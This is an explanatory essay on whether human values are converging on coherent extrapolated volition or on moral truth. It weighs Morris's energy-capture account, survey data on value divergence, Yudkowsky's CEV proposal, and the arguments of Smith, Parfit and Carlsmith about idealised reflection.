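# Do human values converge on coherent extrapolated volition or moral truth?

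## What it means for values to converge

Value evolution is change over generations in what a population considers good, right or acceptable, whatever the cause. Hardly anyone doubts that it happens, but people disagree about why it happens and where, if anywhere, it leads. One view is that people are slowly working their way toward values that deserve to be adopted. These might be the moral truth, or what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). A rival view is that values depend on material conditions, above all how much energy a society captures and how rich and secure its members are, and will change again when those conditions do.

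According to the notes to 80,000 Hours' *#134*, a podcast interview with the historian Ian Morris, most farming societies of a thousand years ago thought slavery was natural and expected wives to obey their husbands and commoners their monarchs. Most hunter-gatherer groups had little patience with would-be rulers and did not expect lifelong monogamy of men or women. Today slavery is illegal in every country, and defending it would end a politician's career.

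Morris's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) starts from a smaller case. On a dig in the Greek village of Assiros in 1982, Morris and fellow students met an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him carrying a bulging sack. One student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris explains both the reply and the students' surprise by how their societies got energy. On his account, the villager held the values of a farming society, while the students held those of a fossil-fuel society.

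The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that slavery ended "because slavery was unjust" and people gradually came to see that it was. Morris's explanation works whether or not slavery was ever wrong, but Huemer's requires that it was wrong all along, including when Aristotle described the just capture of slaves as a kind of hunting.

Huemer's answer therefore depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, divides the view into three claims: moral judgments can be true or false, at least some of them are true, and what makes them true does not depend on human perceptions, attitudes or practices. Most realists add that people can know some of these truths, though Hassan treats this as optional. Huemer includes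 it in his definition, so he counts as an antirealist anyone who denies that there are objective moral truths or that we know any. Huemer's version is more useful for a dispute about history, because a moral truth that nobody could detect would not help explain why anyone freed a slave.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does not require moral realism, because what people would want after reflection still depends on people. An antirealist can therefore believe that human values are converging on CEV, while a realist can believe that they are converging on moral truth, which they consider better.

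### Direction, convergence and correctness

Writers on moral progress often conflate claims that need separate evidence. One is that values have moved in a particular direction, for instance toward equality and away from violence. Another is that the values of different societies have become more alike, which is what convergence means here. A further claim is that values are approaching a standard that would make them correct, whether moral truth or CEV.

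A made-up example shows how much these can differ. Suppose three societies are scored from 0 to 100 on how acceptable their members find divorce. The table gives their scores at a first date and two possible sets of scores at a later date. The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from their average.

| | First date | Later date, case 1 | Later date, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
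| Society A | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Society B | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Society C | 40 | 75 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 8.2 | 20.4 | 0 |

In case 1 every society has become more accepting of divorce, so there is a clear common direction. But the societies have diverged, because C has moved much faster than A and the spread has more than doubled. In case 2 A rose and C fell until they met in the middle, so the societies have converged completely, although the average has not changed.

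We can't tell from the table whether the societies are getting closer to the truth unless we know the correct score. If it is 90, the average distance from the truth falls from 60 points to 40 in case 1, where the societies grew apart, and stays at 60 in case 2, where they came to agree perfectly. If the correct score is 10, the societies in case 1 have on average moved further from the truth.

Case 1 is close to what has happened in recent decades. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) used data from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, covering 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The study scored answers to 40 questions from 0 to 1 and measured the standard deviation of the country averages in each round of the survey. The spread tended to grow on 27 of the 40 questions. Between their first and latest surveys, Australians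 went from 0.45 to 0.74 on whether divorce is justifiable, and Pakistanis from 0.10 to 0.15. Both countries moved in the same direction, but the gap between them grew from 0.35 to 0.59. On some questions, countries moved in opposite directions. The proportion of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Researchers who believe values are moving in a strong common direction have also noticed that they are not converging. A review of *Modernization, Culture Change and Democracy*, a book by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, quotes Inglehart as saying that modernisation pushes different countries' values the same way and that those values "have not been converging". *Cultures and Persons*, a survey of research on cultural difference, reports Welzel's finding that emancipative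 values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group, rose in almost every country sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Jackson and Medvedev are less sure of the common direction, because they find that the averages for Asia and Africa stayed roughly stable on the questions where answers diverged most.

A widening gap now does not rule out convergence later. If every society is climbing toward the top of the same scale and some set off earlier, the spread will grow while the leaders pull away and shrink once the rest catch up. Legal slavery seems to have gone through the whole of this cycle: states that nearly all permitted it gave way to a world in which some did and some did not, and then to one in which none do. Democracy may be halfway. Huemer counts no genuine democracies in 1800, by modern standards, and reckons that about half of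 all countries are democracies now. Score each country 1 if it is a democracy and 0 if it is not, and the standard deviation has gone from zero to 0.5, the highest it can be. (Laws and constitutions are only a rough guide to what people value, but Huemer uses them as evidence of it, and the arithmetic would be the same for beliefs.)

This is awkward for Huemer, who moves quickly through the three claims. The historical part of his paper mostly gives evidence of the direction in which values have changed, such as falling murder rates, the abolition of torture, votes for women and the end of empires. He calls this the liberalisation of values, meaning a shift toward the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. A few pages later he uses the same evidence to claim that societies "are converging on a liberal value system", and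 then treats that convergence as a reason to think liberalism is true. The step from direction to convergence is reasonable for slavery, but for democracy convergence is so far a forecast.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same mistake. It describes moral views as broadly converging on liberal democratic values and cites the World Values Survey's finding that values shift in a certain way as societies industrialise, but that finding is about the direction of change rather than convergence.

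The essay is much more cautious about whether these values are correct. People today got their values from whatever process produced present-day values, so it is no surprise that they think those values better than their ancestors'. Nor is it surprising that history has trended toward present-day values, since the same would be true of any values that happened to prevail today. The trend may still be toward the truth, but people's approval of where it has led is weak evidence that it is.

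Even the claim about direction depends on which period one starts from. Morris holds that foragers tend to value equality over most kinds of hierarchy, that farmers value hierarchy over equality, and that fossil-fuel societies have returned to valuing most kinds of equality. Tolerance of violence, by contrast,s falls at each stage in his account. If that is right, a history that starts with farming societies will show a long move toward equality, but adding the foragers will show that values first moved far away from it.

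### Agreement in history and agreement under ideal conditions

The word "convergence" is also ambiguous because it can mean that people have in fact come to agree, or that they *would* agree if they reasoned well from good information. Philosophers who argue about moral realism mostly care about hypothetical agreement. Hassan calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist even if everyone involved were rational, willing to revise their views on new evidence and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. Many philosophers think that widespread fundamental disagreement would refute moral realism, but disagreement that exists only because people are badly informed would not.

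Agreement under ideal conditions and agreement in real life can each occur without the other. In an example from Forethought, two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect the law to have different consequences. They would agree if they had the same facts, but they may never have them, and so may go on disagreeing.

The reverse case is probably more common. The Mormon Church defended polygamy as a religious practice until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The church and the rest of the country converged, but probably not because of the argument over marriage.

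Hassan calls such causes arational, meaning that they produce agreement by means other than good reasons, and finds several of them even where people do argue. An audience may yield to a gifted or good-looking speaker. A minority living under another people's institutions may lack the means to maintain its own outlook, let alone defend it. People also dislike standing out. In an experiment from the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif projected a spot of light in a dark room so that it appeared to move. Asked separately, people reported very different movements. When they had to describe the movement in front of a group, their reports became more alike, but this was no evidence that any of them had seen the light correctly.

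The philosopher Michael Smith argued that because moral argument has tended to produce agreement in the past, on slavery and workers' rights for example, there is reason to expect that fully rational people would agree. He also argued that the best explanation of this tendency is that there are moral truths to find. Hassan grants the historical premise for the sake of argument, but objects that the inference works only if people changed their minds because they saw that the arguments were sound. A general trend toward agreement cannot show that they did, so it is necessary to study how particular changes came about.

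Bernard Williams made a related point in 1985, in a passage that Hassan quotes. Williams held that scientists may converge on an answer because it represents how things are. He allowed that people might well converge in ethics too, but he thought it would be a mistake to believe that the way things are had guided them there. As Hassan remarks, this is a thesis and not yet an argument. Still, it rightly places the burden on explaining why people agree.

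A person can be confident that values would converge under ideal reflection and still expect this never to happen, because humanity may never get the chance to reflect. Forethought asks whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and care about bringing it about. It asks separately how likely those conditions are. An early lock-in, in which some set of values becomes fixed for a very long time, could prevent a good outcome even if reflection would have led everyone to the same values.

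### The study of future values

In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), the philosopher John Danaher proposes a field of study that would systematically investigate the "axiological possibility space" of future human and post-human civilisations, and how a civilisation might move within it. An axiology is a theory of what is good and bad. Danaher's version includes a list of goods and bads, an account of who counts morally, a ranking of these things, and a view about how to treat what is valuable, such as by maximising or protecting it. The possibility space is every combination of these.

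Values can then change in three ways. A society can add something to its list of goods and bads or remove something, as many industrial societies did when they stopped counting premarital sex as bad. It can widen or narrow the circle of beings that matter. It can also re-rank the goods, bads and beings it already recognizes. The end of slavery widened the circle if slave-owning societies had given slaves no moral standing, and was a re-ranking if they had given them a low one. This complicates the three-society example above, because two societies might come to agree on which beings matter while disagreeing more about what is good for them.

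Danaher distinguishes intellectual causes of value change, such as new arguments and inspiring examples, from material ones, such as new technology, and classifies Morris's explanation as material. Danaher doubts that any large change is purely one or the other. Ideas lead people to build machines, and the machines change what people find possible or worthwhile to care about.

The obvious objection is that nobody can predict how values will change. Danaher more or less concedes this, and aims instead to map a range of scenarios and plan for them, guided by history, cross-cultural comparison and psychology. A deeper worry is that people cannot think beyond the moral outlook they were raised in. Danaher replies that historians of science manage to understand theories they don't believe, and that people can explore a foreign morality in the same way, as tourists.

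We can study how values will probably change or how they should change. Neither question presupposes a position on moral realism. Even if moral truths are eternal, people's awareness of them has varied and could get worse. Jim Buhler, whose *Predicting what future people value* introduces a series of posts on the subject, lists among the open questions whether some form of moral convergence is coming soon and whether anyone is likely to pursue coherent extrapolated volition. In reply to a reader who saw the project mainly as a way for antirealists to find wiser values, Buhler points out that realists have just as much reason to want a forecast, because the process that shapes future values may not select for wisdom and they might want to change it.

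The user Noosphere89 compares the two views directly in a comment on their "shortform" page, which is for brief, informal posts, at the online forum LessWrong. Noosphere89 judges that Morris's book gives a much more plausible picture of how values evolve than accounts on which they converge on CEV or moral truth, or accounts that emphasize arbitrary social factors. The comment also forecasts the values of a world in which AI has taken over economic and political work.

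Noosphere89 acknowledges the book's influence on their thinking but offers very little argument for the ranking, so anyone who wants to check it has to assemble the case from other sources. The comment treats CEV and moral truth as a single target, though an argument against one may not apply to the other. It also does not challenge direction or convergence, and could hardly do so, because Morris himself expects societies with the same source of energy to end up with similar values. Morris's account casts doubt on a final standard, however. If energy capture determines values, Morris suggests, then philosophers looking for one perfect system of values for everyone are perhaps wasting their time, and today's most cherished values will probably stop being useful fairly soon. Noosphere89 more or less assumes both that energy capture determines values and that these conclusions follow.

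## How coherent extrapolated volition is defined

Coherent extrapolated volition was first proposed as a goal for a superintelligent AI, on the assumption that programmers could build one that reliably pursues whatever goal they give it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes that the AI should first work out what humanity would want under better conditions than the present ones, and then act on that. The paper is informal and openly provisional. Yudkowsky expected it to be out of date within weeks, and he left in some rules he had already had second thoughts about.

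### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes, A and B. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision" and box B his "volition", because Fred wanted box A only to get the diamond and would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. A friend who knew this wouldn't help Fred by giving him box A, even though he asked for it.

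To find Fred's volition, the friend imagines changing one of Fred's beliefs while leaving his desire for the diamond alone, and asks what Fred would then choose. This change is so small that people hardly notice making it. It is much larger if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question is what code a superintelligence should run. He would need years of teaching, would probably give up many of his people's beliefs along the way, and might reach any of several answers depending on chance. But part of the answer is easy, because Fred would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

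### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky summarizes CEV, in terms he calls poetic, as what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Knowing more corrects factual mistakes, like Fred's about the boxes. Thinking faster also includes thinking better. Someone might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see a simpler way and prefer it, without having learned any new facts.

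Being more the people we wish we were is a bigger step, because it changes motives as well as beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, but makes up the explanation that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Both desires are Fred's, but the clause gives priority to the one he would stand by. Arbital's reference entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* concedes that this raises further questions about which parts of a person should control the others.

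People also form their values by living with other people, so an AI should not predict what each of them would conclude alone. Extrapolating people as if they had grown up further together brings in the social influences that make people kinder. Some of these influences would be arational in Hassan's sense, since they change minds without giving good reasons. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky lets the extrapolation leave out influences that people would not want included.

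The AI should then act only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", by which Yudkowsky means convergence across humanity's possible futures. If humanity might go on to make either of two choices, the AI should keep both open. Yudkowsky also requires agreement between people, in that their wishes must cohere. Coherence depends on how strong and consistent the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%.

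Finally, the definition applies to itself. A desire does not count if the people who have it would not want it to, and if humanity would prefer a different procedure from CEV, the AI should switch to that one. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what arrangement humanity wants.

Coherent extrapolated volition does not require people to agree about everything. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example of people who all want not to be eaten by a paperclip-making machine but like different pizza toppings. The AI should stop the machine and not interfere with the choice of toppings. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "coherent" means the AI should act on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition, not that the volition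 must be coherent. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, adds that conflict also depends on resources. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples, but may well have one if there is only one apple.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that CEV suggests all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that our best selves would reject. Yudkowsky lists causes like these as reasons why people's wishes might cohere, but he also allows that humanity may want nothing coherent, and insists that the AI must not force an answer in that case. The objection therefore applies more to his hope that wishes will cohere than to his definition of CEV.

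### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and admits that they are makeshift. Two of them are spread, which means unpredictability, and muddle, which means inconsistency. Your volition about bananas is spread out if the best anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting one tomorrow. It is muddled if you would not want the banana when you got it but would complain when you didn't.

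Distance is how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard it explained, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, the conclusion would seem obvious only after long education and argument. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve here. At a long distance, your present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible, not just outrageous.

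All three weaken the case for acting on an extrapolation, but they weaken it less when the extrapolation says to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely. (He later moved the rules about how much agreement an action needs out of the starting procedure, because they might make the programmers' own mistakes too hard to correct.)

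These measures do not capture disagreement. Two people's volitions could each be predictable, consistent and easy to explain to their owners, and still conflict.

### Why Yudkowsky proposed it

The proposal starts from the fact that values change. An AI that enforced its makers' list of good values would lock in any mistakes they shared with their contemporaries. Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, they might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. A modern list could look just as bad later. Yudkowsky points out that slavery once seemed normal and harmless, and wonders whether people will one day say the same of keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school.

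The programmers also cannot just tell the AI to do what is right, because they have to give it a question it can compute. CEV is meant to provide such a question without specifying which values people should end up with. It treats a change of values as an improvement if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

Yudkowsky also wanted a goal that people with opposed values could accept. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely want their AI to do good and are afraid of their own errors. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would never take the advice "Obey the Qur'an", but they could tell him not to trust his present self, to ask what he would want if he knew more and thought for longer, and to include the whole world in the exercise. He could give them the same advice. Arbital compares this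 to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to find out, and adds that the agreement is easier to keep while nobody knows the answer. It also says CEV is far too difficult a goal for anyone's first superintelligence.

### Extrapolation as a theory of what is right

Yudkowsky has a related theory about what the word "right" means. In Arbital's account of the theory, someone who asks what is right is asking what they would conclude if they extended their present way of deciding with more knowledge, more arguments, and more self-knowledge and self-control. In his 2008 blog post *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky describes his present values as an approximation to the morality he would hold after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

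Arbital explains the idea with an analogy to counting apples. If there are six apples on a table, someone who counts seven is wrong, even though nothing on the table is labelled "6". A pill that made you see seven would not add an apple. Similarly, a pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right, because "right" means the result of extrapolating the mind you actually have. The pill would only cause you to act on something else.

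People can also be wrong about their own morality. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky imagines Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong. Bob may be mistaken about what a fetus can perceive, or his upbringing may still influence him in a way he would not want.

Arbital classifies the theory as moral realism because, under it, there is a fact about what is right that people can get wrong. The theory fits less well with Hassan's definition, in which moral truth does not depend on human attitudes. Under the theory, a person's mind determines which question they are asking when they ask what is right, so people with sufficiently different minds would be asking different questions.

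The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that if Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, they disagree, yet on Yudkowsky's theory each may be correctly reporting a different standard. Yudkowsky replied that neither can tell what their own morality ultimately implies, and that both can reasonably presume they share a standard. If they do not, they were wrong to think they disagreed. Chappell answered that shared standards are essential to morality, and that a person whom no argument could persuade may still be mistaken.

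Chappell holds that there is one moral truth for everyone, however people reason, while Yudkowsky holds that there is one only if people's extrapolated values agree.

The definition of humanity's CEV does not make it morally right. Yudkowsky writes that a CEV has "no moral authority", and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. In 2004 he also thought it quite unlikely that there was a single unifying moral theory to discover.

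Later writers have described CEV in ways that seem opposed. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) treats it as an attempt to uncover something "true and deep", while *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) calls it "volitional all the way down". Both descriptions fit, because finding CEV would mean discovering a fact about people's wishes.

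### From a hypothetical result to a forecast

Fred's volition is box B because he would choose it if he knew the diamond was there. This holds even if he takes box A, finds it empty and goes home without learning where the diamond is. CEV is hypothetical in the same way, so it is compatible with human values improving, drifting at random or following energy capture, and with humanity dying out.

When a reader asked whether the extrapolation would take past and present people as data and extend the trends, Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind, to which the AI would add knowledge and time to think. Arbital also rejects asking an AI what civilisations would think a thousand years from now, because not every change is an improvement. By then, people might have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their own brains.

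Someone who thinks that history is carrying human values toward CEV by way of reflection therefore has to add several premises:

- People will in fact reflect, under conditions something like those in the definition. They need accurate information, a wide range of arguments and freedom from manipulation, and no early lock-in can cut the process short.
- Their reflection will agree on enough to give history a common destination, which is a large question in itself.
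- They will act on the result. People often fail to do what they think best, and those who reflect most carefully may have little power.
- The destination will stay put. Arbital defines CEV by the wishes of people now alive, but other people will replace them. If reflection leads to different places from different starting values, the CEV of people alive in 2500 may not be ours.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance. Values could still reach CEV by luck, or because prosperity happened to push them there, but then reflection would not be the explanation.

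Yudkowsky believed in past moral progress, writing in 2004 that humanity's moral ideas "have improved greatly over the last few thousand years". He came closest to a forecast when a reader mentioned what most humans will eventually want once they are wise and smart enough. Yudkowsky replied that this was exactly what extrapolated volition was supposed to guess. In that reply he did not say whether humans will ever become that wise.

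In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), Yudkowsky raised a doubt much like Forethought's, that past moral changes might be a random walk that only looks like progress. He asked readers for evidence of a real direction and an explanation of what produced it. He said he had his own ideas but did not give them in that post.

Neither Yudkowsky's 2004 paper nor these 2008 posts claim that history will reach CEV unaided. In 2004 he instead predicted that a carelessly built AI would probably kill everyone unless someone solved the problem of making AI safe. If he had expected history to get there without help, he would have had much less reason to propose a machine for finding CEV. Yudkowsky therefore can't be counted as a defender of the forecast that Noosphere89 rejects in favour of Morris's account. If Morris is right, it is harder to believe that people reasoned their way to their present values,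 but what they would want after ideal reflection is a separate question.

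## Whether reflection would lead different people to the same values

Yudkowsky left open whether humanity's extrapolated wishes would cohere. Anyone who forecasts that human values will converge on CEV has to assume that they would, because if reflection led people to different values, there would be no single set of values to converge on. The question also matters to moral realists, because many philosophers think that lasting disagreement among ideal reasoners would count heavily against moral truth.

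### Mistakes that reflection would correct

The simplest argument that reflection would lead people to agree is that they often disagree because someone has made a mistake. Some mistakes are about facts, as in the earlier example of two people who expect different results from legalising euthanasia. Others are faulty inferences. Forethought calls an error of reasoning "transparent" if the person who made it can see it once someone points it out. If enough moral disagreement comes from wrong facts and transparent errors, people who make fewer mistakes should agree more. Forethought also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that people may have made slow progress on the old problems of philosophy because human brains are badly suited to the work. If so, better minds might settle these problems.

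Discovering that your beliefs are inconsistent does not always tell you which one to give up. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on idealised values Forethought cites, imagines a man called Giovanni who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These beliefs are inconsistent, and Giovanni would give up the third if he had to choose. Someone else who began with the same beliefs might give up the second and start donating. Both would then be consistent, but they would disagree about whether buying the suit is fine, which they used to agree on.

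Some realists argue that people in moral disputes mostly share the same values and differ about other things. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* objects that this makes realism depend on a convergence of values that does not exist. The objection is hard to assess in general because few disputes have a record of how much each side's view depends on facts.

One large experiment, America in One Room, gives some idea of how far information and discussion can bring people together. In September 2019 the political scientists James Fishkin and Larry Diamond and their colleagues brought 523 registered American voters, chosen to represent the electorate, to Texas for a long weekend. Participants read briefing papers with arguments for and against proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment, discussed the proposals in small groups with moderators, and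 questioned experts. They answered the same survey before and after, as did a control group of 844 people who did not attend.

Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%.

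The control group makes it unlikely that the week's news caused these changes. It is harder to say whether anyone's values changed. Policy opinions depend on both values and expectations about what a policy will do, so a Republican who learned how costly mass removals would be could change position without a change in values. Some participants may also have moved toward the group as Sherif's subjects did, using other people's answers as a guide when they were unsure of their own. All of them also lived under the same constitution and had argued about the same issues for years. The experiment is good evidence that some political disagreements can shrink in a few days, but these may be easier to reduce than others.

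### Smith's fully rational agents

According to *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999), Michael Smith tries in *The Moral Problem* (1994) to reconcile the belief that moral statements are objective with the belief that they motivate people. These beliefs are hard to combine if motivation always comes from desires, because desires vary. Smith therefore bases reasons for action on what people would desire if they were fully rational, and argues that fully rational people would all desire the same things.

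In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) explains that Smith counts people as fully rational if they have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options vividly, choosing effective means, and trying to make one's desires coherent and justified. Depression and apathy must not interfere. These conditions don't specify what people should end up wanting. Smith could have guaranteed agreement by counting people as rational only if they reached the approved answers, but that agreement would not have been evidence that reflection leads people to the same values.

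Tastes are an obvious problem for convergence, since it is hard to believe that full information would make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith answers that a person's tastes are part of their circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a bar with very good wine. Two people with different tastes can therefore agree on what to do in each other's circumstances as well as their own.

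Sobel thinks this deals with tastes quite well, but not with what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. He is also against cruelty, and he does not want to be cruel even if he comes to want it. Some ideals are not moral. A person may want to dress fashionably even in a future where they no longer care about clothes, while admitting that others are free to dress as they like. Smith's kind of convergence would require rational people to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and to share the same ideals, including personal ones like this.

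Smith also claims that if fully rational people did not converge, nobody would have any reasons for action. Sobel points out that whether you have a reason to avoid pain would then depend on whether every other rational agent agrees with you. It seems much more natural to say that if you like chocolate better than vanilla, you have a reason to choose chocolate.

Smith's evidence is mostly historical, and Hassan objected that the cause of each agreement matters. Sobel adds that the people who reached agreement in the past usually had a lot in common already. They shared words such as "cruel" and "brave", which people use to judge an action as well as describe it. Such people can discover through argument that they already agree, but Smith needs examples of people with radically different desires, upbringings and moral vocabularies who came to agree through accurate information and sound reasoning.

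Smith endorses Derek Parfit's 1984 remark that religious belief had prevented the free development of moral reasoning, so non-religious ethics was still very young and might yet reach agreement. Sobel replies that if this is true, much of the agreement in the historical record depended on religious authority, which makes it weak evidence about what people would conclude if they reasoned freely.

Smith needs all possible rational agents to agree, however different they are at the start. CEV concerns only people alive now, who share a biology and many experiences. Sobel's argument therefore does not rule out CEV, though it removes some of the best evidence that people would agree.

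### Parfit's mountain

In his later book, *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claims that people would have similar normative beliefs under ideal conditions. According to a set of seminar notes, *outline for presentation, Nov. 5* (2013), everyone would have to know all the relevant non-normative facts, meaning facts that are not about what is good or what anyone ought to do. They would also have to use the same normative concepts, understand the relevant arguments and reflect on them carefully, and be free of distorting influences. In the notes, "similar" means that nearly everyone's beliefs would be similar enough, which allows for the occasional error.

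This is an empirical claim, although nobody can test it. It also depends on what counts as a distorting influence. If the term covered anything that leads people to false moral beliefs, then anyone who still disagreed would be under a distorting influence by definition. In the notes, the term therefore covers only faults in how people reach their beliefs. Self-interest might count, if it makes a slave owner ignore an argument he would accept from anybody else.

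Parfit's best evidence for convergence comes from moral philosophers, who still disagree despite having had more time than most people to examine the arguments. He argues that the best versions of three traditions that seem deeply opposed agree about which acts are wrong. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally will. Rule consequentialists look for the rules that would make things go best if people accepted them. Contractualists look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit concludes that supporters of the three traditions have been "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

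In his review *On What Matters Volumes 1 and 2*, Mark Schroeder doubts that Parfit's argument from a Kantian principle to rule consequentialism shows as much agreement as Parfit thinks. The argument relies on Parfit's own views about reasons, rationality and value, which he does not defend on Kantian grounds. If it works, it shows that a principle many Kantians do not hold is equivalent to rule consequentialism, given assumptions many Kantians reject. That may be an important result in moral theory, but it is poor evidence that actual Kantians would come to agree with actual consequentialists if they kept reflecting, because they might never accept the assumptions.

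Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, raises a different difficulty by giving examples of disagreement that no amount of reflection seems able to remove. We can imagine aliens who sincerely think pain is good in itself, or, in Parfit's own example, people who care about pain unless it will happen on a future Tuesday. Neither group need be confused about logic or about how pain feels. Parfit answered that the mere possibility of such disagreement would challenge our beliefs much less than deep actual disagreement. In a 2018 blog post, *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters*, Chappell complained that Parfit had given no argument for this, and asked what new evidence we get from learning that a coherent view has real supporters.

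The difference matters considerably for a forecast of human history, since imaginary aliens will not affect it and people who are indifferent to future Tuesdays seem to be rare. It may matter less for moral knowledge. Chappell, a realist, holds that some people simply start with a psychology that fits the moral facts and others do not, even if no argument could persuade the others. If so, some people could know a moral truth that reflection would never lead everyone to accept. A lack of convergence would then refute the forecast that human values will converge, but it would not refute moral realism.

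### Too many ways to reflect

Yudkowsky, Smith and Parfit each describe different ideal conditions for reflection. In Smith's, people are free of depression, while in Yudkowsky's, they have grown up further together and become more like the people they wish they were. If these conditions lead to different values, someone has to decide which conditions count.

Carlsmith argues that there may be no neutral way to idealise a person. He is criticising the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. People have a tangle of desires, habits and half-formed principles. If they had a clear set of goals instead, idealisation would only have to improve their knowledge and leave the goals alone. We also cannot choose the procedure that is best at finding the correct values, because on this view values are correct only because the procedure produces them.

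The most promising candidate is full information. Carlsmith points out that a being who really knew everything relevant would be nothing like him, and imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something it can't explain to him, though it offers an analogy with abstract jazz. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, which the being says would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't see, or it may have turned into something whose wishes he has no reason to care about.

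More ordinary cases have the same structure. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether an ideal process of reflection would include reading it. He now thinks the novel would corrupt him, but after reading it he would think it had shown him he was wrong. The order of experiences may matter too, since two people who read the same books in a different order may end up with different values.

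Some evidence suggests that the order in which people consider moral cases affects the judgments of even trained reasoners. In a study published in 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral cases in varying orders to 324 philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside academia. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. People who judged the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The effects were about as large for philosophers as for everyone else, and the order also influenced which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

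In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would reduce the effects. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on that issue, or who said they had held a stable opinion about it beforehand.

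These order effects appeared in answers given within minutes. Someone with years to think could try the cases in both orders and notice the difference, so the studies do not show that order would still matter at the end of ideal reflection, though they make it harder to assume that it would not. A person who notices that they condemn diverting the trolley after one order and accept it after the other still has to decide which verdict to keep.

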